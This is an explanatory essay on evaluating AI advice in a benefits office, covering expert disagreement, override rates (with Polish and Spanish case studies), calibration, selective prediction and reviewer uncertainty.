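D_o is the observed disagreement between marks given to the same case, and D_e is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the marks among the cases. Alpha works with any number of experts and uses whatever marks exist, leaving out cases with only one mark. It can also give some disagreements more weight than others, so that on a severity scale, "no effect" against "harm that the office cannot undo" counts for more than "no effect" against "a short delay". For the two sets of claims above, alpha is 0.29 and 0.84, almost the same as kappa.

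### What disagreement does to an accuracy figure

Suppose the office asks a third expert to decide the eight split claims and treats the result as the reference answer for all 100. The AI matches the reference on 86 of the 92 undisputed claims and 4 of the 8 disputed ones. A rival matches it on 82 undisputed claims and all 8 disputed ones, so both systems score 90%. But the rival made ten errors on claims the first two experts agreed on, while the first system made six. The rival's score also depends heavily on who broke the ties, because a third expert who decided all eight the other way would have lowered it to 82%.

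The office could instead report accuracy on undisputed claims separately and give a range for the total. Depending on how the disputes are settled, the first system is right on 86% to 94% of claims and the rival on 82% to 90%. Abou Mrad and colleagues similarly recommend reporting results separately for cases where clinicians agreed and cases where they disagreed.

Reporting results separately by how much experts agreed can change how AI compares with people. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024) measured how often the reference condition was among the top three suggestions. In one of its two datasets, dermatologists scored 92% and the AI 82% on cases where a panel of three was unanimous. Where all three panel members disagreed, the scores were 62% and 63%. An evaluator who looked only at the cases where all three disagreed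 would have missed the AI's ten-point deficit on the unanimous ones. In the other dataset, dermatologists scored higher at every level of agreement, and their lead was again largest on the unanimous cases.

Stutz and colleagues treated the reference answer as uncertain. They tested AI classifiers that choose from 419 skin conditions, using cases for which several dermatologists had each ranked the likely conditions. The usual method combines the rankings into a single top condition and marks the AI against it. Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to generate many sets of probabilities consistent with the rankings. They marked the AI against the top condition in each set and averaged the results.

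In one case, the six dermatologists' rankings left two leading candidates, melanoma (a dangerous cancer) and haemangioma (a usually harmless growth of blood vessels). One classifier listed haemangioma but not melanoma in its top three, which contained the top condition in 70% of the generated sets. Another classifier listed both and scored 100%. If haemangioma had been the only reference answer, both classifiers would have received full marks, even though only one had raised the possibility of cancer.

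Across the whole dataset, the top condition was substantially uncertain in at least a quarter of cases, and accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable sets. The ordinary method typically overestimated performance. However, the new figures depend on the statistical model, and with a different one the first classifier's 70% became 52%. They also depend on how far the evaluator trusts the dermatologists. No level of trust is obviously correct, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of levels.

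Another approach avoids choosing a reference answer. The discrepancy ratio, which Lovchinsky, Daks and colleagues (2020), in *Discrepancy Ratio*, proposed, compares an AI's disagreement with individual experts to the experts' disagreement with one another. On two medical imaging tasks, they found that their models outperformed even the best experts on this measure. A simple version for the benefits office would be

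ratio = average AI–expert disagreement / average expert–expert disagreement

The two experts differ on 8 claims in 100. If the AI agrees with them on all 92 undisputed claims, it will side with one of them on each of the other 8, so it will differ from each expert on 4 claims on average. The ratio of AI-expert disagreement to disagreement between the experts is then 4/8, or 0.5, and it would be the same if the AI settled the disputed claims by tossing a coin. If the AI also contradicts both experts on 4 undisputed claims, the ratio rises to 8/8, or 1. An AI can therefore be as close to the experts as they are to each other while getting 4 undisputed claims wrong.

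*How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025), which compares AI diagnoses with the range of expert opinion, found that experts often differed more from each other than AI models differed from the expert consensus. But a consensus lies somewhere among the individual opinions, so a system can be close to it without having better judgement than the experts.

Disagreement also limits what a high score can prove. If every claim has a correct answer and each expert independently gets 4% wrong, two experts will agree about 92% of the time. A perfect AI will agree with either of them 96% of the time, so an AI can score higher than the rate at which experts agree with each other, though people sometimes assume that rate is a strict ceiling. But if the office marks the perfect AI against one expert's answers, it will wrongly record a 4% error rate.

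### When disagreement is noise to remove

There is good reason to treat much of this disagreement as a defect. Sylolypavan and colleagues follow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors in defining noise as unwanted variability in judgements that should ideally be identical. It is unfair for a disability claimant's income to depend on which psychiatrist was available, even if the difference is described as a range of expert opinion.

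Noise can also carry over into AI systems. In a study by Sylolypavan and colleagues, 11 intensive-care consultants rated how ill patients were from the same 60 records, and agreement between them had a kappa of 0.38. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings. When they ran the models on patients from another hospital dataset, average agreement between pairs of models was only 0.26. Majority votes consistently produced suboptimal models. Combining only the sets of ratings that a model could learn to reproduce worked better in most cases. This method filters out erratic ratings, but it could also favour a consultant who makes the same mistake every time.

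Training experts can remove some noise. *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* (Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues, 2019), an earlier report on the Swiss claimants, compared psychiatrists who had limited training with a group who had more intensive training and used it sooner. In the first group, the measurement error in judgements of work capacity was 24.6 percentage points, and 62% of paired judgements were within 25 points of each other. In the second group, the error was 19.4 points and the share was 74%. The study didn't randomise the training. The psychiatrists' ability to distinguish between claimants hardly differed between the groups, at 0.43 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

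If disagreement is only random error, and the office only wants to know which of two systems is more accurate, it may do better to collect one mark on each of 300 claims than three marks on each of 100, because the larger sample outweighs the occasional wrong mark. But with one mark per claim, the office can't check whether the disagreement really is random, or find the claims on which experts would disagree.

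Whether to resolve disagreement or keep it depends on the question experts are asked. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of an AI-written medical note. If clinicians disagree about whether the note preserved an instruction to seek emergency care, they should settle the matter, because it is a question of fact, and mark the AI against the answer. They can also disagree for good reasons about whether the note is complete enough, and in that case the evaluator should report where the AI falls within the range of their judgements.

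For the benefits office, a misread income or a work-capacity rating that breaks the written rules is noise. A dispute about what "regularly" means is not noise if it persists after the experts have seen the complete file, reread it and discussed it. The office still has to give the claimant one answer, and whoever has authority over the rule should decide which reading applies. Until they do, the office has no basis for counting the AI's choice of either reading as an error.

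## What does the rate at which people override the AI show?

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. It is cheap to collect because the benefits office's reviewers already disagree with the AI in their ordinary work, and software can count how often. Assembling a panel of experts to see where they disagree takes more time and money. But the override rate is hard to interpret, because reviewers can override right advice as well as wrong advice.

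With the earlier quantities a (the AI's accuracy), c (the catch rate) and f (the wrong-override rate),

override rate = af + (1 − a)c

The first term is the right advice that reviewers spoil, and the second is the wrong advice that they correct. Spoiling right advice lowers final accuracy and correcting wrong advice raises it, but both raise the override rate. Two teams that review 1,000 claims with the same AI, which is right on 900 of them, can therefore have the same override rate and very different results:

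| Team | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | Errors corrected | Right advice spoiled | Override rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 2% | 80 | 18 | 9.8% | 96.2% |
| B | 8% | 10% | 8 | 90 | 9.8% | 81.8% |

Team B's claimants would be better off if the office accepted all the AI's advice. A manager who saw only the 9.8% might conclude that both teams were checking the AI with equal care.

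Even with no other data, the override rate is an upper limit on how much review can raise accuracy, because reviewers have to override the AI to correct an error. If the office's expert panel also finds that the AI is wrong on 10% of claims, reviewers who override only 2% catch at most a fifth of the errors. The override rate can therefore prove that review is weak if it is very low, but it can't prove that review is strong.

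### Checking overrides and acceptances

To tell the two teams apart, the office can have someone decide the overridden claims again without seeing the AI's advice or the first reviewer's decision. It should mix in some accepted claims, so that the second reviewer can't assume that someone found fault with the advice. If r is the override rate and p is the share of overrides that were right, then for yes-or-no decisions

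final accuracy = a + r(2p − 1)

Review improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. Team A was right in 80 of its 98 overrides (82%), which raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points. Team B was right in 8 of its 98 (8%), which lowered accuracy by 8.2 points. The office can estimate this gain or loss by rechecking the 98 claims a team overrode, without knowing how accurate the AI is. Claims on which experts legitimately differ need a separate count.

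The overridden claims contain no information about the errors that reviewers missed, so the office also needs a random sample of accepted claims. Each team accepts 902 claims, of which 20 are wrong for Team A and 92 are wrong for Team B. A sample of 100 would therefore contain about 2 errors for Team A and about 10 for Team B. That is enough to distinguish these teams but not to measure a good team's catch rate precisely. The office would estimate that Team A catches 90% of errors if its sample contained one error, but only 69% if it contained four.

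Appeals and other later outcomes, such as a payroll record showing that someone was ineligible, can provide some of the answers with less work, but they arrive late. In some fields the override also changes the outcome, which makes it harder to judge whether the override was right.

### Poland: 0.58% of cases

Poland's profiling system for the unemployed used 24 data points to assign each person a profile, and its override rate is one of the better documented. According to a 2015 ministry report cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once. An evaluator who used only the second figure could describe overriding as common, although it was rare.

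Later findings make it hard to believe that the profiles were accurate enough to justify such a low rate. *Poland*, an article from AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, describes a review in which the country's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and capable of discrimination. Single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile, for which job centres offered little help. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against the system on procedural grounds, because parliament should have set out in law which data the system used, and the government then decided to scrap it.

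None of these findings shows what share of the profiles were wrong. But if at least 5% were, counsellors openly corrected fewer than one in eight of the wrong ones.

The 0.58% counts only open overrides, so it understates how much people influenced the results. Counsellors also entered the answers on which the algorithm relied. When a homeless person's difficulties matched none of the 22 listed obstacles to work, some counsellors ticked the closest option, while others made sure the person ended up in the third profile regardless of how the algorithm would have scored them. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and that some worked around it without overtly correcting it.

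A benefits office could have the same problem if a reviewer changed a claimant's recorded income until the AI gave the advice the reviewer wanted. The software would then record that the reviewer had accepted the AI's advice. To detect this, the office would have to keep the original inputs and advice as well as the final decision.

Offices also differed in ways that a national average doesn't show. According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer made the final decision in practice in many areas, while in others its result was one part of a broader assessment. Sometimes staff adjusted a profile to meet the unemployed person's expectations, which would count as an override even if the original profile was right.

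### Spain: the same 95% for over a decade

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be abused again. The score helps determine her protection, and officers can change it. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, reports that officers left 95% of scores unaltered, an override rate of about 5%. Eticas took the figure from a 2014 publication and did not count the cases itself. Elsewhere the audit uses the same figure for the share of officers who chose not to alter the score, which is a different claim, as the two Polish percentages illustrate.

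The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), a New York Times report, also puts acceptance at about 95%, but doesn't give the period or the number of assessments. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) attributes the 95% to the Eticas audit and concludes that human oversight becomes a formality. That may be true, but a 5% override rate can't establish it without evidence about which scores officers should have changed.

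The strongest evidence of harm comes from cases in which police assessed a woman's risk and her attacker later killed her. In 2022, officers in Madrid accepted a "low risk" score for Lobna Hemid, and she went home with no further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later (*An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her*, The Star, 2024). Sanz Gallardo cites an analysis of 247 women murdered after a police assessment, which found that the system had rated 55 of them at low or negligible risk.

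Those 55 are 22% of the deaths, whereas about 85% of women with active cases in November 2024 were rated as being at little risk. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap suggests that the scores separate more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones. Deaths can occur even when the risk is low, so a death after a low score doesn't by itself prove that the score was wrong or that the officer should have raised it.

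To find out whether officers override well, researchers would have to take women who began with the same score and compare those whose score officers raised with those whose score they left unchanged. Even this comparison would be hard to interpret, because raising a score brings more protection, such as regular patrols. If no attack follows, the patrols may have prevented one, or the woman may not have been in danger.

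According to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025), VioGén 2 replaced the earlier system in October 2024, and a new police protocol took effect on 1 July 2025. The software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, and police must enter more information. Both changes could alter how often officers disagree with it, so the old 95% figure is a poor guide to current practice. The regional government, Comunidad de Madrid, has called for a review because VioGén 2's protection levels had put three of the last four women killed in the region at low risk. Four deaths are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are a good reason to check accepted scores as well as overridden ones.

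Experiments can show more directly whether people's overrides respond to the quality of the advice. EDPS describes a 2025 study in which the EU's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received advice from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice. An employer comparing override rates would have been unlikely to identify the biased system.

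### A fall from 87.64% to 33.29%

Providers have an interest in showing that professionals accept their systems' advice, and a falling override rate looks like good evidence of this. In *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025) report that the override rate fell from 87.64% to 33.29% on 6,689 heart and circulatory cases after they introduced a framework that took account of the AI's confidence and transparency. They interpret the fall as showing that AI diagnoses matched clinicians' assessments substantially better.

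No clinician accepted or rejected any of this advice. The cases came from the records of a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. A language model, Qwen 2.5, produced a diagnosis for each and rated both its own confidence and the clarity of its reasoning. A formula then combined three scores:

total = w₁ × confidence + w₂ × similarity + w₃ × length

The similarity score measures how closely the AI's diagnosis matches the one already in the patient's record. A diagnosis gets the full length score if it is 30 to 100 characters long. If the weighted total falls below a threshold, the study counts the diagnosis as overridden. The weights and the threshold depend on the model's rating of how transparent its own reasoning is.

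Suppose a diagnosis has a confidence score of 0.8, a suitable length and a similarity of only 0.1 to the diagnosis in the record. If the model rates its transparency as high, the total is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.63. This is above the threshold of 0.55, so the formula accepts the diagnosis. If the model rates its transparency as moderate, the total is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.61. This is below the threshold for moderate transparency, which is 0.65, so the formula overrides the same diagnosis.

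The 87.64% came from an earlier version of this procedure, before Yu and colleagues adjusted the thresholds and other settings and refined the model. They tried to balance wrongly accepted diagnoses against wrongly rejected ones, penalising wrong acceptances more heavily. But they don't report how many of the accepted diagnoses were correct, so a reader can't tell how much of the fall came from better diagnoses rather than a more lenient formula.

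Yu and colleagues also found that the override rate was 99.3% when the model's confidence was between 70% and 79%, but only 1.7% when it was 90% or more. They take this as evidence that well-calibrated confidence could increase clinicians' trust. But confidence is an input to the formula, usually the one with the largest weight, so a pattern like this was almost inevitable. (The text gives the 1.7% as 390 of 2,298 cases, which would be 17%; the study's totals imply about 40 cases.) The formula also needs the diagnosis from the patient's record, so it could not be used in this form on a patient who has not yet been diagnosed. Yu and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and plan to compare its override rates with those of real physicians.

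The study is therefore evidence about a scoring rule, and it can't show whether clinicians received better advice, learned when to trust it or merely deferred to it. Had real reviewers produced the fall, all three explanations would still be possible. Suppose overrides in the benefits office drop from 125 to 95 in 1,000 claims:

| Situation | AI right | Errors corrected | Right advice spoiled | Overrides | Right after review |
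|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 900 | 80 | 45 | 125 | 935 |
| After, with better advice | 940 | 48 | 47 | 95 | 941 |
| After, with better-judged trust | 900 | 80 | 15 | 95 | 965 |
| After, with more deference | 900 | 60 | 35 | 95 | 925 |

If the advice improves, reviewers have fewer errors to correct. If reviewers get better at judging when to trust the advice, they correct as many errors as before but overturn correct advice less often. If they become more deferential, they override both correct and incorrect advice less often, and 10 more claimants get the wrong decision. The office could tell which of these had happened only by checking both overrides and acceptances.

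### Effort, blame and targets

Reviewers don't override every output they think is wrong. Accepting advice may take one click, while overriding it means writing an explanation. In Poland, counsellors had to enter a justification for each change into the system, where the ministry could inspect it, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. If each written justification took ten minutes, Team A's 98 overrides would take more than 16 hours, and a tired reviewer might correct only the most obvious errors. Written reasons help the office understand why people disagree with the AI, so it shouldn't simply abolish them. It could ask for shorter reasons, and also ask for them on a random sample of acceptances, so that approving wrong advice isn't always the easier choice.

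The difference in effort matters more when workloads are heavy. When profiling began, each Polish counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. According to ministry statistics from December 2014, the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to complete. Under those conditions, a counsellor could accept a profile without having had time to form an opinion about it. Eticas cites a suggestion that Spanish officers also become less willing to question VioGén as their workload rises.

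Fear of blame can discourage overrides even when reviewers have enough time. EDPS notes that people may leave a recommendation in place because they fear the consequences of wrongly overriding it. Polish staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Reviewers who accept wrong advice can point to the system, but they are solely responsible for a wrong override. A low override rate may therefore reflect management more than reviewers' attention or the AI's quality. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, argues that research on oversight has concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected such contextual factors.

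A manager worried about rubber-stamping might set a minimum override rate, but reviewers can meet it without reading the claims. Suppose the AI gives the right answer on 90% of 1,000 claims. If reviewers reverse its advice on 50 of them at random, they will on average spoil 45 right answers and correct 5 wrong ones. Accuracy falls to 86%, while the office records a 5% override rate that looks like evidence of active review.

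A maximum override rate is no safer. If the office treats overrides as a sign of inefficiency and limits them to 3%, even reviewers who never make a mistake can correct only 30 of the AI's 100 errors. An unusual rate is still a good reason to investigate, provided reviewers don't benefit from changing it. The office could start by rechecking claims from the teams or types of case where the rate has changed most.

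## How can a deployer find out where the uncertainty lies?

Rechecking claims takes time, so the benefits office wants to know in advance which ones are most likely to be wrong. Doubt about a claim may come from the AI, which may have learned from few claims of that kind. It may also come from the claim itself, if a document is missing or the rule is vague, or from the reviewer, who may never have applied that rule before.

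The remedy depends on the source of the uncertainty. A better model won't supply a missing payslip, and a complete file won't help a reviewer who doesn't know the rule. A single confidence figure from the AI tends to mix uncertainty from the model with uncertainty from the file, and it leaves out the reviewer's, so the office needs several ways to find the source.

### Checking the AI's confidence

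Many AI systems can attach a confidence to each answer, either as a stated number or as a probability that the software computes internally. Calibration is the match between that confidence and how often the answers are right. To check it, the office can group claims by the AI's stated confidence and mark each group against reference answers:

| Stated confidence | Claims | Wrong | Actually right |
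|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 5 | 99% |
| 95% | 300 | 15 | 95% |
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 60% |

The AI is well calibrated on 800 claims and badly overconfident on the other 200. Averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of claims, gives the expected calibration error, here 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04. A common alternative is the Brier score, which avoids having to group the claims:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

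The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. This AI scores 0.075. It would score 0.067 if it stated 60% for the last group.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to compare 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without inside knowledge. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and stating 25% each time. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

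The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so it should appear next to the accuracy figure. Gemini was right on 82.7% of the questions and the volunteer on 70.5%. The volunteer got almost the same Brier score despite making many more mistakes, so they must have been better at sensing which of their answers were weak, though this is one person's result on one test.

An AI's confidence can be far too high and still help rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. On average, it stated a 61.7% chance of resolving each one, but it resolved 10.3%. It still tended to state higher chances for those it went on to resolve. Confidence can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking. If an AI states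 90% on every claim and is right on 90% of them, the office can't use its confidence to choose which claims to check.

The confidence score also depends on how the office asks for it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports experiments, mainly on small open models, in which the score for an identical answer changed with the instructions and surrounding text. A provider's calibration figures may therefore not apply to the office's prompt.

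### Letting the AI keep the cases it is sure of

Selective prediction means accepting the AI's answer when its confidence is high enough and sending the rest elsewhere. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers often trace the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, which weighed the cost of an error against the cost of declining to answer. The share of cases the AI keeps is its coverage, and the error rate among those cases is its risk. The benefits office can work out both from the calibration table:

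| The AI keeps claims with confidence of | Coverage | Errors among claims kept | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 5 of 500 | 1% |
| 95% or more | 80% | 20 of 800 | 2.5% |
| 80% or more | 100% | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |

Plotting risk against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve. If confidence is worthless, risk is about 10% at every level of coverage. If confidence is informative, the curve stays low until near the end, then rises steeply as the AI takes on the claims it is least sure about. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports real results with a similar pattern. The model's error rate was 7.31% on all 1,218 test answers and 2.56% on the most confident 80%, and it made no errors on the most confident 35%.

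A deployer can turn one point on the curve into a review rule. Suppose the office sends reviewers only the 200 claims with the lowest confidence and, as before, they catch 60% of errors and spoil 2% of right answers. They correct 48 errors and spoil about 2 right answers, so final accuracy is 94.6%, compared with 94.2% when they reviewed all 1,000 claims. Reviewing the other 800 claims did slightly more harm than good, because it corrected 12 errors and spoiled about 16 right answers.

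That calculation assumes that reviewers do as well on the AI's hardest claims as on the rest, but those claims may be hard for people too. If reviewers catch only 20% of the errors among those 200 claims, final accuracy is 91.4%, barely better than the AI alone.

A deployer may also have few thresholds to choose from. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) tested nine language models on yes-or-no questions, in 25 combinations of model and dataset. The models' stated confidence generally ranked cases well, but they used only 1 to 13 distinct confidence levels. The benefits office has three levels. If its reviewers have time for 100 claims, no threshold will select exactly 100, and the office would have to pick 100 at random from the 200 claims at the lowest level.

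Recalibration, such as replacing 80% with 60%, corrects the numbers without creating new levels. Asking each model ten questions about a case and combining the answers usually produced hundreds of levels. But it took ten times as many calls and sometimes made the ranking worse, even for strong models.

Any review rule leaves some confident mistakes among the cases that nobody checks. German breast screening shows how a deployer can count them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that labelled 56.7% of 461,818 examinations as normal. Radiologists read those examinations anyway and found cancer in 45 of them, about 1.6% of all the cancers detected. This count excludes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

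The same system alerted radiologists when they judged an examination normal that it had rated highly suspicious. They saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. So the system's confidence was useful both for finding examinations that needed little attention and for prompting a second look. Vara, which makes the system, took part in the study. The benefits office could get a similar count by having experts decide a random sample of the 800 claims that its rule leaves unreviewed.

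### Asking the AI more than once

When an AI gives no usable confidence score, a deployer can run the same case several times, or change the set-up in ways that shouldn't matter, and see whether the answer changes. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, did both with questions put to the UK Prime Minister between 1997 and 2008. Human coders had already assigned each question to one of 21 policy topics. Yorke drew 1,200 questions, oversampling rare topics, and had GPT-4o label them under eight set-ups. The default prompt contained topic descriptions, a coding rule and six examples. Other set-ups left out the examples, asked for reasoning before the label, added the historical period or the speaker's party, or allowed a free-text answer.

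Accuracy against the human codes hardly varied, from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. An office comparing those scores would have seen no reason to prefer one set-up. Yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the set-up. Yorke's figures for the 1,199 questions with a complete set of labels divide as follows:

| Labels from the eight set-ups | Questions | Share |
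|---|---|---|
| All matched the human code | 717 | 59.8% |
| All agreed on a different topic | 191 | 15.9% |
| Differed, and some matched the human code | 215 | 17.9% |
| Differed, and none matched the human code | 76 | 6.3% |

Disagreement between set-ups was a good sign that a label might be wrong. The default set-up's label differed from the human code on about 60% of the questions where the set-ups disagreed and 21% of those where they agreed. But over half of its apparent errors (191) were on questions where all eight set-ups agreed, because there were many more of those questions. All eight used the same model, so they could easily share a mistake.

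Some of the 191 may be errors by the human coders, or questions with more than one reasonable label. In one disputed case, an MP asked for help for women facing violence from their partners and described a refuge in financial crisis. The human code was Law and Crime. Five set-ups also chose that label, and three chose Social Welfare. A better model wouldn't remove this doubt, because it comes from the case itself.

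Yorke then dropped every disputed question, which raised the default set-up's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels. This result is legitimate if the report also states that coverage fell to 76%, and if someone deals with the other 24%. A provider who published only the 79.0% would be reporting accuracy on an easier set of questions than its customer has to handle.

Breaking the results down by topic revealed a problem that checking only for disagreement between set-ups would have partly missed. The eight set-ups gave 480 labels to the 60 questions on Public Lands, and 440 of them differed from the human code. Dropping the questions on which the set-ups disagreed removed half of the 60. Since only 40 labels matched the human code, all eight set-ups can have matched it on at most five of the remaining questions, so they must have agreed on a different topic for about 25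 or more. Either the model misunderstood the category, or the human coders used it in a way that the descriptions didn't convey. The benefits office should likewise check accuracy for each type of claim, including types on which the AI seems consistent.

Repeating an identical prompt revealed less uncertainty than changing the set-up. Yorke ran the default set-up five times, and pairs of runs differed on an average of 2.78% of labels, while the alternative set-ups each differed from the default on 5.0% to 11.6%. Over all five runs, 5.42% of questions changed label at least once. Yorke did the repeats about five months after the main experiment, and the model may have changed in between, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the set-up.

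UK guidance describes sending uncertain outputs to human reviewers. Yorke tried a simple version of this, flagging every output with a score below 0.99. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across the eight set-ups. In the default set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of outputs, and accuracy was 83.6% among the unflagged outputs, compared with 69.6% overall. In the set-up that asked for step-by-step reasoning, it flagged 0.9%, and accuracy among the unflagged outputs was 68.7%, almost the same as the overall 68.5%.

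The score may not have measured the model's confidence in its final label, so the experiment does not show that reasoning makes the model overconfident. The score was the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic code at one chosen point in its output, and when reasoning came first, that point could fall before the final answer. Yorke also did not observe reviewers' decisions, so the experiment shows how many cases a rule would send to people but not what they would do with them. It covers one task and one older model, and the percentages may not carry over to a current system. An office that changes its prompt should still check how the change affects its review rule, because a rule that used to send 360 claims in 1,000 to reviewers could start sending 9 while accuracy stays the same.

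### Finding doubt among reviewers

Reviewers can rate their own confidence, and the office can check their calibration with the same kind of table it uses for the AI. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues, 2026), four junior radiologists could mark readings as uncertain. The share each marked ranged from 8.5% to 22.6%, so a rule based on reviewers' doubts would create very different workloads depending on who was on duty.

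The researchers then reversed the usual review rule and let the AI decide the readings that the radiologists were unsure about. Specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, rose to 91.1% from 83.6% or 87.3%, depending on how the uncertain readings are counted. (The study's abstract and results text attribute the 91.1% to another arrangement, but its results table and discussion attribute it to this one.) Sensitivity, the share of cancers found, rose to 70.5% from 54.8% on one way of counting and from 67.3% on the other, though the second difference could be due to chance. The study also left out cases that experts had originally classed as "probably benign", which are among those where doubt is most likely.

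Confidence ratings are most useful if reviewers give them before they see the AI's advice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents changed their confidence, mostly upward, in 19.2% of readings after seeing the AI's output, but changed their classification in only 9.7%. No group reread the images without AI, so a second look might explain some of the increase. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* reports that AI support made dental clinicians more confident even in their wrong decisions. A rating given after seeing the AI's advice may therefore reflect the AI's influence more than the difficulty of the case.

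Hesitation is easier to record, since software can log how long a reviewer spends on each claim. In the German screening study, the median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations that the AI had labelled normal, 30 seconds for those it had left unclassified and 99 seconds for those with an alert. But the radiologists could see the label, and an alert gave them an extra task, so these times don't measure doubt alone. Long files also take longer to read. The office would get a better measure by comparing the time on each claim with the same reviewer's usual time on similar claims.

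When reviewers refer a claim to someone else, their reasons can show where the doubt lies. "Missing payslip" suggests that the case lacks evidence, while "I haven't applied this rule before" suggests that the reviewer lacks experience. But referrals alone will undercount doubt. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed software developers about what they do when they can't verify part of a proposed change to a program in time. If a person had written the change, 44.7% would ask for specific evidence, 19.8% would approve it and note the uncertainty, and only 11.0% would ask another reviewer. About half would act differently if an AI had written the change, and a much larger share would block it. The benefits office should therefore give reviewers a quick way to record doubt on claims they decide themselves.

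### Does showing uncertainty help people?

Once the office knows which outputs are doubtful, it can tell reviewers, and this affects their confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users were less confident when a staffing forecast showed its uncertainty, but their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task.

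In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, physicians reviewed AI-marked scans faster when they had uncertainty information, taking 38.6 seconds on average instead of 45.2. They also trusted the AI more, rating it 3.8 out of 5 instead of 3.2. They may have concentrated on the doubtful areas, or they may have checked less because the extra information made the AI look more trustworthy. Both explanations fit the trust and speed results, so a deployer would need to compare the catch rate and wrong-override rate with and without the uncertainty display.

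*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in US college admissions that bears on whether uncertainty people can't see affects their decisions. The researchers built two models to predict whether a selective university would admit an applicant, training one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave 73.2% of applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10. Their scores differed least for the strongest and weakest applicants and most for those in the middle.

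For each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 cycle, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see. The officers didn't know which model had produced the score, and the screen gave no sign that another model might score the applicant differently. Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33). That effect could easily be chance, and it didn't consistently grow with the gap between the two scores.

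Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected by which model supplied the score. The data rule out effects above about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a one-point effect, which the data can't exclude, would still raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment also doesn't show whether officers ignored the score or used it but discounted small differences. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, alongside essays and recommendation letters. A caseworker may respond much more strongly to a direct recommendation to refuse a claim.

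### When uncertainty falls unevenly

An AI usually has less to learn from when a group is small or its records are incomplete. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 claimants recently arrived in the country and have short employment records. The review rule sends 80 of them (40%) to a reviewer, compared with 120 of the other 800 (15%), even though the threshold is the same for everyone.

The AI can also be wrong about its own uncertainty for one group. Suppose 60 of the 300 claims with 95% confidence come from recent arrivals, and the AI is right on 51 of those (85%) and on 234 of the other 240 (97.5%). Its overall accuracy is still exactly 95%, so the calibration table looks fine, and the deployer would find the problem only by checking calibration within each group. If nobody reviews claims at this confidence level, 15% of the recent arrivals among them get a wrong decision, compared with 2.5% of everyone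 else.

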